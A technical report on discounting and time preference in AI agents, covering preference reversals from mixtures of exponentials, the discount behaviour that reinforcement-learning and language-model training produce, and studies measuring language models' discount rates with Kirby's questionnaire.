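| | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Tuesday, fixed weights | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Tuesday, updated weights | 16 | 20 | 30 |

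Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an advanced AI agent could remove its inconsistency by rewriting its discount function as 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. If the agent does this on Monday, the values on Tuesday are 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, the same as on Monday. Apart from scale, the rewritten function is the updated hyperbola. So an agent whose discounting comes from an uncertain hazard doesn't need the rewrite, because ordinary learning has the same effect.

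### Which rewards reverse

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem guarantees only that a mixture with fixed weights will reverse for some rewards. To find out which, suppose the agent can have x at delay T or a larger reward y at delay T + d. It now prefers the larger one if y × D(T+d) is more than x × D(T), which means that y/x is above D(T)/D(T+d). When the smaller reward becomes available, the agent prefers to take it if x is more than y × D(d), which means that y/x is below 1/D(d). A reversal therefore happens when

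D(T)/D(T+d) < y/x < 1/D(d).

For the hyperbola, this reversal window runs from 1 + kd/(1 + kT) to 1 + kd. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, it runs from 1.5 to 2, and the reward ratio of 30/16, or 1.875, falls inside it. The agent is indifferent between the rewards when the time left until the smaller one is d/(y/x − 1) − 1/k, which is 0.143 days here. If time is continuous, the agent prefers the 30 until about three and a half hours before it could have the 16, then switches to the 16.

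The next table gives the window for two rewards one step apart. A reversal happens if y/x is between the lower limit for a given T and the upper limit.

| Discount curve, with fixed weights | Lower limit, T = 1 | Lower limit, T = 3 | Lower limit, T = 10 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 2.00 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.556, δ = 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
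| 0.9 on 0.5 and 0.1 on 0.999 | 1.69 | 1.36 | 1.01 | 1.82 |
| Half on 0.95 and half on 0.94 | 1.0582 | 1.0581 | 1.0579 | 1.0582 |

The window widens as the rewards move further away, because the agent's patient part determines its plans for the distant future, while its impatient part largely determines its immediate choices. With the mostly impatient mixture, the agent plans ten steps ahead of time to wait for almost any improvement, but when the time comes to choose, it refuses to wait for an improvement of less than 82%.

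The quasi-hyperbolic window has the same lower limit at every T, so the agent's ranking doesn't change until the smaller reward is immediate. Asking again before then would not reveal a reversal. For smooth mixtures in continuous time, however, *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* shows that, for any two dates and any shift towards the present, the agent will reverse its ranking of some pair of rewards.

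But the window can be too narrow to matter. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, a reversal occurs only if the larger reward is between 5.79% and 5.82% bigger than the smaller one, even at T = 10. Such an agent is inconsistent in theory, but an evaluator might run many tests without seeing a reversal.

### Checking whether the weights are fixed

An evaluator who suspects a mixture can measure the discount curve at the start and again after the agent has run for a while. Suppose the first measurement gives a hyperbola with k = 1 per day. After nine days, an agent with fixed weights still values a reward one day away at 0.50 of an immediate one, while an agent that has updated its weights values it at 0.91. That difference is large enough to detect even if the agent's choices are noisy.

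The test relies on three easily confused properties. Preferences are stationary if moving two rewards later by the same amount never changes today's ranking. They are time-invariant if the agent ranks rewards at given delays the same way whatever the date. They are time-consistent if later rankings agree with earlier ones. Halevy (2015) shows that any two imply the third. A true mixture isn't stationary, so it can't be both time-invariant and time-consistent. It is time-invariant if its weights stay fixed and time-consistent if they are updated.

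If the curve changes between the two measurements, the weights aren't fixed, but the agent is consistent only if the later curve matches D(s+t)/D(s). An agent that updates its weights too little will still reverse sometimes, and one that updates them too much may reverse in the other direction, first planning to take the smaller reward and then deciding to wait.

The measurements have to come from the same running agent. If the evaluator starts a fresh copy for each question, every copy begins with the original weights, so the curve will look the same each time, even if each copy would have updated its weights as time passed. An agent also can't update properly unless it can tell how much time has passed, from its memory or surroundings.

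A simpler check is to test for a reversal directly. The evaluator picks two rewards whose ratio is near the middle of the predicted window, asks the agent which it plans to take, and asks again when the smaller one is available. The test works best with rewards whose sizes and dates the agent has no reason to doubt, because doubt could give it a good reason to change its mind.

### Uncertainty that causes reversals and uncertainty that doesn't

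Sozou's agent prefers to have things sooner only because it might lose them by waiting. In 1999, Omar Azfar added a pure time preference, one independent of that risk, in exponential form. He found that the agent's apparent discount rate still fell with delay while its choices stayed consistent. Halevy (2005) proves more generally, in *Diminishing Impatience*, that an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule is time-consistent under any pattern of hazard if and only if its pure time preference is exponential.

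The discount curve is the product of a pure time preference and a probability of survival. Once the agent has survived to time s, its probability of surviving to each later date is the original probability divided by the probability of surviving to s. This rescales every date equally, so it can't change a ranking. The pure time preference depends only on the delay, which is always measured from the present, so Strotz's argument applies to it and only the exponential form is consistent.

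One of Halevy's examples is a promise that may be worthless. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that whoever is offering it rewards will never pay, and is otherwise perfectly patient. It prefers 100 now to a promise of 110 in a year, which is worth 88. It also prefers a promise of 110 in eleven years to a promise of 100 in ten, since these are worth 88 and 80. If it is asked both questions on the same day, its answers match those of a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.8. But if the 100 is actually on offer ten years later, the agent has learned that the promise was good, so it waits for the 110 as planned.

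The discount curve can be a mixture of exponentials even when nobody's hazard is constant. Human mortality rises with age, and Halevy considers a person who knows this but doesn't know how frail they are. As they survive, they come to think they are less frail than they had feared. If their beliefs about frailty follow an exponential distribution, the hazard they expect falls over time as long as it starts above b, the rate at which ageing increases it. In that case, expanding the survival probability as a power series shows that it is a mixture of exponentials with rates b, 2b, 3b and so on.

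Weitzman's planner averages exponentials just as Sozou's agent does, but it is uncertain about the right discount rate for the far future rather than about a hazard. Halevy credits Azfar with noticing that this leads to inconsistent choices. Surviving another year is evidence that the hazard is low, but it isn't evidence about how much the future ought to count, so the planner has no reason to shift the weights and they stay fixed.

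The same hyperbolic discount curve can come from beliefs about hazards, which an agent should update as it survives, or from tastes, which survival shouldn't change. The curve doesn't show which, and in an AI agent it may come from neither, since training could produce hyperbolic choices without any belief about hazards. This is a good reason to measure the agent's discounting at two different times instead of relying on guesses about the curve's origin.

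Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, object that Sozou's model fails to explain the reversals that made hyperbolic discounting interesting. Their example is a tax return that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. In February most people would choose April 1, but as the day approaches they would rather put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin say that Sozou's model predicts the opposite, because the expected hazard falls the longer the task fails to go away, and the person should become more determined to do it early. They are right that the model can't produce the switch, but they overstate its prediction a little. The lower hazard raises the weights on both dates in the same proportion, so the person's preference should stay the same.

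Their own explanation is uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose a reward of 10 is due on day 10 and a reward of 15 on day 20, and the agent can wait for only one of them. Each has a 4% chance of arriving on any given day before it is due, and the agent discounts at a known hazard rate of 0.1 per day. At the start, the 10 is worth about 4.7 and the 15 about 5.6, largely because the 15 has an 80% chance of coming early. If neither has come by day 10, the agent can have the 10 at once, while the 15 is now worth only about 8.2, so it switches to the 10.

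The agent switches because it has learned that the larger reward didn't come early, although the switch looks like a preference reversal. On day 0 it would have no reason to prevent itself from switching. The switch is a mistake only if the dates were certain all along and the agent acted as if they weren't. Dasgupta and Maskin think pigeons make this mistake in experiments with fixed delays because they evolved to deal with food that arrives unpredictably. An AI agent trained where rewards often came early might make the same mistake in a test with fixed dates.

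### Agents with several objectives

A mixture can also come from combining the preferences of several people. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* retells Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv's example of a household in which Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. If each can have 10 today or 15 tomorrow, the total discounted values are 20 and 19.5, so the household takes the 10. If the same choice is one day further away, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so the household plans to wait. It will reverse that plan when the day comes, even though neither person's own preference changes.

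Jackson and Yariv prove in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) that when people discount at different rates, any way of combining their preferences must be time-inconsistent if it never passes up a benefit to everyone and doesn't simply follow one person. *Decreasing Impatience* mentions two later papers that avoid this result by weakening the requirement about benefits to everyone.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, give a simpler solution. They point out that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency includes time invariance, which requires the group to use the same weights at every date. Without that requirement, the group is consistent if, at every step, it multiplies each person's weight by their discount factor and rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the household, equal weights become 0.385 for Constantine and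 0.615 for Patience after one day. The 15 is then worth 10.27, which is more than 10, so the household waits as planned.

The formula is the same as the one for learning from survival, but nobody has learned anything here. Constantine's weight falls to less than 1% after ten days simply because he cared less about the tenth day at the start, and he might reasonably complain when that day comes. Millner and Heal reply that, if welfare means how well someone's whole life goes, the shifting weights amount to treating each person's lifetime equally throughout. They accept that people's own choices can't settle whether the group should be consistent or time-invariant.

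AI agents face the same difficulty when they serve several people or pursue several goals. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that either works or plays at each step. Playing earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

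| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But after playing once, the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. If it doesn't foresee this, it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

This agent would also pass a careless test. It discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.5 when choosing only when to play, and with a factor of 0.9 when choosing only when to work. Each set of choices is consistent, and the reversal appears only when the agent has to trade one kind of reward against the other. An evaluator therefore needs to test choices between different kinds of reward as well as choices within each.

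Pitis proves that no way of combining the objectives can avoid the problem if the combined preferences can depend only on the agent's present situation, and not on its history. In that case, four conditions contradict one another: the combined preferences follow the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty; they are time-consistent; two prospects that are equally good for every objective are equally good overall; and the method of combining works for any set of discount factors and gives every objective some influence.

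The proof begins with a result by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, with constant weights. If two prospects are equally good for the first objective but not for the second, delaying both by one step shrinks the difference in their combined value by the second objective's discount factor. Consistency requires that difference to shrink by the combined discount factor, so the combined factor must equal the second objective's. By the same argument with the objectives swapped, it must also equal the first objective's, which is impossible if the two objectives have different discount factors.

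Letting the weights depend on history solves this problem. It makes the reward non-Markovian, meaning that the present situation isn't enough to determine it. As in Millner and Heal's formula, each objective's weight is multiplied by its own discount factor at every step. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts working.

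Storing the whole history would take a lot of memory, but the agent needs only one extra number for each objective, a running product that tracks how far that objective's weight has shifted. Pitis adds these numbers to the agent's state. The agent's preferences then depend only on this enlarged state, and they are consistent. The extra numbers play the same role as the beliefs of an agent that learns from survival.

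Pitis doesn't think designers should always want perfect consistency, because a perfectly consistent agent keeps carrying out the preferences of its first step even if the people it serves have changed their minds. He suggests a compromise that moves the weights part of the way back to their starting values at each step, by an amount that depends on a number η between 0 and 1. The weights update fully at η = 1 and stay fixed at η = 0. In a version of the example where preferences gradually shift towards occasional play, the value judged by the first step's preferences is 3.200 with η = 1, 3.105 with η = 0.9 and 2.635 with η = 0. Lowering η from 1 to 0.9 therefore reduces that value by only about 3%, while giving later preferences some influence.

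### How much a small inconsistency can cost

Lattimore and Hutter prove a general limit on how much value an agent loses by replanning at every step instead of carrying out its original plan, as measured by its original weights. The limit depends on the gaps between the agent's weights at different steps, where the gap between two steps is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights on all the remaining dates. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the sum of the gaps between successive steps, plus the gap between the first step and the last one that matters, plus whatever value remains after that. Multiplying all the weights at one step by the same number changes the gaps but not the agent's choices, so it makes sense to choose the scale that keeps the gaps small.

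For the mixture of 0.95 and 0.94 with fixed weights, the limit is about 0.22 out of a possible total value of 18.3, so replanning can lose this agent little more than 1% of that total in any environment.

The limit also applies to programs that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Planning this way makes even an exponential agent inconsistent. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a horizon of 50 steps, the loss is at most about 0.10 out of a possible 9.95. With a horizon of 10 steps, the limit is 4.5 out of 6.5, which does not rule out a large loss.

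Small gaps can still be serious if the weights are also small. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives no weight to the current step and a small equal weight, δ, to every later step before a deadline. The gap between any two steps is only δ. The agent can start a steady stream of rewards at any time, but starting one step later always looks slightly better, so it keeps delaying until almost nothing is left. With δ = 0.01 and a deadline at step 100, it loses nearly all of a possible value of about 1.

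Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth yet rarely show serious inconsistency, presumably because few games reward a player for endlessly delaying. A better place to look for inconsistency is a task that does reward delay, such as one where the agent can always improve its work a little more before handing it in.

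## Finding the time preference that reinforcement learning produces

Most programs that train agents by reinforcement learning set a discount factor, but the agent's time preference can differ from the one that factor implies. Designers sometimes choose the factor to make learning more stable, regardless of their actual goal, and many training methods apply it in some parts of a calculation but not others. The length of the training episodes (the separate runs in which an agent practises a task) also affects what the agent gains by waiting.

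### Agents built to be mixtures

Standard methods learn the value of an action by moving an estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next situation. This works because γ is the same at every step. Hyperbolic discounting has no such constant, so Fedus and colleagues instead learned many exponentially discounted values and averaged them.

1. Choose a list of discount factors, with most of them near the top of the range. For Atari video games they used ten, the largest being 0.99.
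2. Build a neural network with shared layers that process the current situation, and give it a separate output, or head, for each discount factor. Each head estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each possible action.
3. Train every head in the standard way, using its own factor.
4. Multiply each head's estimate by (1/k)γ^(1/k−1), which is the density that the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt) puts on that factor, and by the gap to the next factor on the list. Add up the results.
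5. Take the action with the highest total.

The calculation is the same however long the agent has been running, so this is a mixture with fixed weights. Over long delays, it also falls much faster than a hyperbola. Because no factor is above 0.99, the average must fall at least as fast as 0.99^t. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps less than 0.005% of its value, while a hyperbola with k = 0.01, the value in the paper's Atari settings, would keep 9%.

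They first tested the method in Pathworld, a simple environment where the agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i, so larger rewards take much longer to reach. In each test episode, the program draws a hidden hazard rate from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent may die on the way. The averaged heads estimated the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single exponential.

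Better estimates didn't always lead to a better choice, though. An exponential agent with a factor of 0.975 also picked the best path, even though it valued path 4 at 2.67 when the correct value was 2.22. The hyperbolic agent's advantage also depended on an accurate assumption about the hazard. When it assumed a k half as large as the true one, its error rose to 0.814, worse than that of the best exponential agent. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the exponential one.

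Pathworld can't show a preference reversal, because the agent makes only one decision. In an environment with a second decision, an agent with a static policy could depart from its earlier plan, because fixed weights would make reversals possible for the reasons Strotz gave. Schultheis and colleagues object that the method's policy is static and so fails to model reversals over time. They are right that the method leaves out one effect, since an agent that discounts because of an unknown hazard should become more patient as it survives, and this one doesn't.

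In their Atari experiments, Fedus and colleagues added their method to Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent, and the new version did better than the original on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games. Another version, trained with the same heads but acting only on the values from a single discount factor, did about as well as the new one. So the improvement seems to have come not from acting on hyperbolic values but from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, which gave the shared layers more to learn from.

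An evaluator who inspected the internals of these two agents would find the same ten discount factors in both. The agents differ in the code that selects the action, which makes one choose by a mixture and the other by a single exponential.

Animals may keep track of several discount factors too. In 2025, *Nature* published two studies of dopamine neurons, whose firing resembles the error signal in this kind of learning. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset et al.) reports that individual neurons in mice discounted at different rates, and that a neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in another. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa et al.) reports that neurons varied both in discounting and in their response to reward size. The researchers could estimate when a reward would come and how large it would be from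 the first 450 milliseconds of activity after a cue. Neither result shows that a mouse chooses by averaging over its neurons. As in the Atari agents, a range of discount factors may help with prediction whatever curve describes the choices.

### Heads that expect different futures

The averaging in step 4 is exact only if every head predicts the results of the same behaviour. Fedus and colleagues prove that it is exact for one fixed policy, meaning one rule for choosing actions. But they train the heads by Q-learning, which in its standard form assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step. If each head uses its own estimates to pick that action, heads with different discount rates may predict the results of different actions.

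Suppose an agent has two equally weighted heads with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. At the next step, it will be able to take a reward of 10 or wait one more step for a reward of 16.

| | 10 at delay 1 | 16 at delay 2 | Value the head learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head with γ = 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Head with γ = 0.9 | 9 | 12.96 | 12.96 |
| Average | 7 | 8.48 | 8.98 |

The agent's best option by its own discount curve is to wait for the 16, which is worth 8.48. But the heads' learned values average 8.98, because the impatient head's value is for taking the 10 and the patient head's value is for waiting for the 16.

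If the agent is now offered 8.7 immediately, it should accept, since 8.7 is more than 8.48. Instead, it compares 8.7 with 8.98 and declines. At the next step it waits for the 16, which is the better choice under both its earlier and its later preferences. Declining the 8.7 is therefore a mistake that involves no preference reversal. If the evaluator withdraws the 10, which the agent was never going to take, the agent accepts the 8.7. Removing an option that the agent doesn't use is therefore a good test for this fault.

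The error is always an overestimate, because the average of the heads' separate maximum values can't be lower than the value of the best single policy. The agent therefore overvalues situations in which its heads disagree about what to do next. A designer can fix this by training every head on the action that the whole agent would choose. The average is then 8.48, and the agent takes the 8.7. The problem could not have shown up in Pathworld, because the heads have no further choices to disagree about after the first one.

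### The discount factor that policy-gradient methods leave out

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After an episode, they make an action more likely if the rewards that followed it were better than expected. If the goal is to maximize the discounted total reward from the start of the episode, the discount factor γ should appear in two places. First, the rewards that followed an action at step t should count less the longer they took to arrive after it. Second, the adjustment for that action should be multiplied by γ^t, because the action came t steps after the start of the episode.

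In practice, programmers leave out the γ^t. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, checked all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that every one omitted it. Only one of the eight original papers drew attention to the omission. Programmers have good reason to leave it out, because with γ = 0.99, an adjustment at step 500 would have less than 1% of the weight of one at step 0, and the program would learn almost nothing from what it observed late in an episode.

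*Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) gives an example of how the omission can change what an agent learns. The state starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 at each step until it reaches 1, whatever the agent does. At each step the agent chooses a number and is penalized by the square of the difference between that number and the state. The agent has only one adjustable parameter, so its average choice must be the same at every step. Without discounting, the best average is about 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.995 it is about 0.45, and with a factor of 0.5 it is about 0.01, because only the first few steps matter much. Algorithms that included the missing factor reached these lower values. The usual algorithms settled near the undiscounted value even when the discount factor in the code was 0.5.

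A formula in Nota and Thomas's paper helps explain this. Without the γ^t, training pushes toward increasing the discounted value at the start of the episode plus 1 − γ times the discounted value at every later step. A reward at step 2 contributes γ² through the value at the start, (1 − γ)γ through the value at step 1, and 1 − γ through the value at step 2. These contributions add up to 1, as they do for a reward at any other step, so the weighted sum of the discounted values equals the undiscounted total reward.

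The training update differs from a true undiscounted one because it leaves out how a change in behaviour affects which states the agent will reach. In Thomas's example, behaviour doesn't affect which states the agent reaches, so the agent ends up maximising the undiscounted total.

When behaviour does affect the states, the agent may not be maximising anything. Nota and Thomas prove this with a task in which the right action at the first step leads to a second step, where the right action earns a reward of 1. The correct update for the discounted goal would multiply the adjustments to behaviour at both steps by γ, and the correct update for the undiscounted goal would multiply neither. The usual update multiplies only the first. They show that no objective has this update as its gradient, the direction in which the objective increases fastest.

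They also construct a task where training leads to the worst possible policy, whether judged by immediate reward or by total reward. The agent has to use the same action probabilities in every state, and the discount factor is 0. Always choosing the good action earns 1 immediately and 99 in total, and always choosing the bad action loses the same amounts. But at the second step, the bad action's advantage in immediate reward is twice the good action's advantage at the first step. The update gives both steps full weight, so the agent learns to choose the bad action every time.

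The omission often makes no difference to time preference. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that if the agent has separate action probabilities for every state, the usual update still reaches the best possible discounted value. Improving a choice in one state then doesn't worsen the choice in another, so it doesn't matter how much weight training gives to each state. The agent therefore discounts exponentially by the factor in the code. The guarantee is weaker for a neural network, which shares its parameters among many states. But the discrepancy in the update shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ, so it should be small for the factors close to 1 that designers usually choose.

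Designers may also pick a discount factor below 1 without wanting the agent to be impatient. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots and judged them by their undiscounted total reward. They tried factors of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1 in the part of the program that estimates values, and the best factor was always below 1. A lower factor reduces the noise in the estimates, and their experiments suggest that it also helps the network learn a useful description of each situation. If a designer chooses 0.99 only to aid training, the agent's effective time preference could be anywhere between that and no discounting.

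None of these training methods is designed to produce a mixture. If the network can treat different states differently, the most likely result is a single exponential, with a discount factor between the one specified in training and 1. If it can't, there may be no discount function that describes all the agent's choices. An evaluator can look for this by offering the agent the same pair of dated rewards in states from early and late in an episode.

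### When episodes end, and whether the agent can tell

An agent gets no reward after an episode ends, so the rule for ending episodes affects its time preference even if the code contains no discounting. In the simplest case, an episode has the same chance of ending at each step, which works like a constant hazard rate. An agent trained with a discount factor of 1 in the code and a 1% chance of ending at each step will act as if its factor were 0.99. If the factor in the code is 0.99 instead, the effective factor is that times the 0.99 chance of continuing, or about 0.98.

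With a fixed limit, an agent's behavior depends a great deal on whether it can tell how long it has been running. Zhang and colleagues limited their robots' episodes to 1,000 steps and included the step number in the agent's observations. Such an agent can work patiently until near the end and then ignore any reward it has no time to collect. As with the earlier agent that knew it would stop at step 100, the fixed deadline keeps its preferences consistent, though its discount curve isn't a mixture of exponentials.

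An agent that has no memory and can't see the step number has to make the same choice whenever it faces the same situation. Suppose episodes last 10 steps and a choice is equally likely to come up at any of them. A reward d steps away then arrives in time with probability 1 − d/10, so training favours an agent with this straight line as its discount function. A straight line that reaches zero can't be a mixture of exponentials either, because the share of value it keeps with each extra step of delay falls as the delay grows. Without the step number, the agent measures every delay from the present, so its preferences can reverse. It values a reward of 8.5 five steps away at 4.25 and a reward of 10 six steps away at 4, so it prefers the 8.5. Five steps later, it could have the 8.5 at once, but it values the 10 at 9 and waits. It has switched to the later reward, whereas a hyperbolic agent switches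 to the earlier one.

Episodes can also produce a true mixture. Suppose half of them have a 5% chance of ending at each step, the other half have a 0.1% chance, and the agent isn't told which kind it is in. At the start, the chance that a reward survives to delay t is half of 0.95^t plus half of 0.999^t. An agent that can tell the time should update these weights as it survives, putting about 93% of the weight on 0.999 after 50 steps. An agent that updates this way never reverses its preferences.

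The agent without a clock can't make this adjustment, but training still moves it away from equal weights. The long episodes last 1,000 steps on average and the short ones 20, so about 98% of the steps it experiences belong to long episodes. If choices are equally likely at every step, training favours fixed weights of about 0.98 on 0.999 and 0.02 on 0.95. Such an agent will have only a few preference reversals. For a wait of 50 steps, it reverses only if the larger reward is about 5.1% to 7.1% bigger than the smaller one, however far ahead it plans.

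| Episodes, with no discounting in the code | The agent can tell the time | The agent can't tell the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance of ending at every step | One exponential, no reversals | The same |
| Fixed length | Hard deadline, no reversals | Straight line, reversals towards the later reward |
| Two unknown chances of ending | Mixture with updated weights, no reversals | Mixture with fixed weights, some reversals |

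An agent that has learned its task perfectly would have these preferences. A real agent's preferences may differ, particularly if training rarely gave it a choice between an early reward and a late one. But an evaluator who knows how the training episodes ended can still predict which kind of discount curve to look for and whether hiding the clock should make a difference.

### Language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training language models. A model writes an answer as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the usual description, each token is an action, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the model receives a single reward at the end. This reward might be 1 if the answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 otherwise.

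Most published training recipes don't discount this reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that developers commonly set the discount factor to 1 because every answer has a finite length. *Hista and Numca* (2026) also sets it to 1, and gives a reward only when the model produces its end-of-text token or reaches the maximum length. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) likewise treats writing an answer as an undiscounted process.

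The code may still contain a discount factor below 1. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), several programs that train models on human preferences use one slightly below 1 when estimating how much better each token was than expected. This reduces noise in long answers, and the final reward remains undiscounted. Someone who inferred from a value of 0.99 there that the model values a reward 1% less for each token of delay would be badly wrong, because at that rate a reward 1,000 tokens away would be worth almost nothing to the model.

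Some training recipes do make the model impatient on purpose, because long answers cost money. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ for every reasoning token before it. They don't discount for the tokens of the final answer, and they don't discount the separate reward for correct formatting. On several sets of maths problems, the models gave much shorter answers and were as accurate as models trained without discounting.

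Their theory explains why the discount factor γ has to be very close to 1. If a model succeeds with probability p and takes L steps on average when it succeeds, the discounted value is approximately p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)). As γ approaches 1, differences in p determine which method has the higher value, and length only breaks ties. With a lower factor, the model may give up accuracy for speed. At γ = 0.9999, a method that is always right after 5,000 reasoning tokens is worth 0.61, while one that is right 80% of the time after 1,000 tokens is worth 0.72, so training would favour the less accurate method.

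When γ is near 1, the best of several equally accurate methods is the same under discounting as under a small fixed penalty for each token. Ayoub and colleagues say the two are equivalent, but a penalty of c per token makes a correct answer after n tokens worth 1 − cn, so its value falls linearly rather than exponentially. The penalty also applies to wrong answers and doesn't grow with the size of the reward. An evaluator can tell the two apart by doubling the rewards. A model that discounts will give up twice as much reward to avoid a delay, while a model that has learned to avoid a fixed penalty will give up the same amount as before.

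The difference test from earlier in the report gives these results:

| Training rule | Value of a correct answer after n tokens | Mixture of exponentials? |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting and no limit | 1 | Yes, with all the weight on γ = 1 |
| No discounting, with a maximum length | 1 up to the limit, then 0 | No |
| Discount factor for each token | γ^n | Yes, with a single factor |
| Fixed charge for each token | 1 − cn | No |
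| Discount factor that varies between tasks the model can't tell apart | Average of the γ^n | Yes, with several factors |

None of these rules should cause preference reversals within an answer, including the last one, which is a mixture of several exponentials. They all score the answer as a whole, and n always counts from its first token. After the model has written 500 tokens, the choice between finishing at token 800 and finishing at token 1,200 depends on the same two scores as it did at the start. This again meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency, because the weights depend on dates instead of delays. The model does have to track roughly how much it has written, which is possible in principle because it has access to its earlier tokens, though it may not count them accurately.

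Preference reversals would be possible if a developer discounted rewards by a mixture of exponentials and always measured delay from the current token, as Fedus and colleagues' agent does from the current step. None of the training recipes described here does that, but they come from published research, and companies don't always disclose how they train their best models.

These recipes measure delay in tokens and reward an answer only once, at the end. During this training, the model never chooses between a small reward today and a larger one next week, so the training gives little reason to expect any particular preference between them. If a model shows a hyperbolic discount curve over days or years when asked to choose, the curve probably comes from the human writing it learned from, or from what people rewarded it for saying, rather than from a discount factor in the code.

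## Measuring time preference in language models

Training on tokens does little to determine how a language model weighs money against delay, so researchers can learn its preferences only by offering it choices. The usual test is a list of choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Psychologists designed it for people, and researchers have given it to language models since at least 2023, often with few changes.

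### From choices to a curve

A questionnaire that Kris Kirby and colleagues published in 1999 has 27 choices between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later, for example $31 today or $85 in seven days. A hyperbolic discounter with discount rate k is indifferent between these two when 85/(1 + 7k) = 31, which makes k about 0.25 per day. An agent's k is therefore higher than this if it takes the $31 and lower if it waits. The break-even k differs between questions, so the evaluator estimates the agent's k by finding the value that fits the most answers.

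Answers near the break-even point are noisy, and many fits add a second parameter for that noise. *TestBED* (2026), a toolkit for choosing informative questions, includes a typical example of such a fit. The participant chooses between some amount today and 100 after a delay, and the program estimates both k and the noise level.

This procedure assumes that the discount curve is a hyperbola. To learn the curve's shape, an evaluator has to find the break-even amount at several delays. If an agent is indifferent between $1,000 now and M times as much at delay n, then 1/M estimates D(n). The evaluator can then see which curve fits the estimates best.

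### Patient on one test and impatient on another

*LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. The choices involved up to $1,000 at delays from a month to 50 years, and the researchers fitted only a hyperbolic discount function. Two years later, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Kirby's questionnaire to four models and found that the models discounted less steeply than people do.

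| | k per day | Value today of $100 in a year | Answers that agree with k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $52 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $63 | 93% |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | $63 | 93% |
| People in the control group | 0.013 | $17 | 96% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $10 | 94% |

The third column extends each hyperbola to a year. An agent that would swap $100 in a year for $63 today is patient only compared with the people in Kirby's study, though Rios-Sialer and colleagues say these answers suggest extreme patience.

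The result also didn't hold when the researchers changed the method. For each of the 27 questions, they varied the later amount, up to 20 times the immediate one, and looked for the point where the model switched its choice. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 questions, and its median k was 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire value and slightly above the human value. Qwen3-8B switched on only eight, with a median of 0.057. The two studies may disagree about whether models are more patient than people partly because they measured patience differently.

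Writing out their reasoning had opposite effects on the two models. The number of questions with a switch point fell from 26 to 10 for the 4B model and rose from 8 to 12 for the 8B model. The 4B model wrote about liquidity and inflation, and chose $31 today over $620 in a week. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the smaller model more biased towards the present and the larger one paradoxically patient. I put less weight on the count than they do, because a switch point can be missing either when a model always takes the earlier money or when it always waits.

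The 8B model showed the clearest case of extra patience when it was told to answer as a heroin patient. With written reasoning, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions. It even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, writing that this might help with impulse control. The written reasons don't always match the choice. In the same role, the 4B model wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days.

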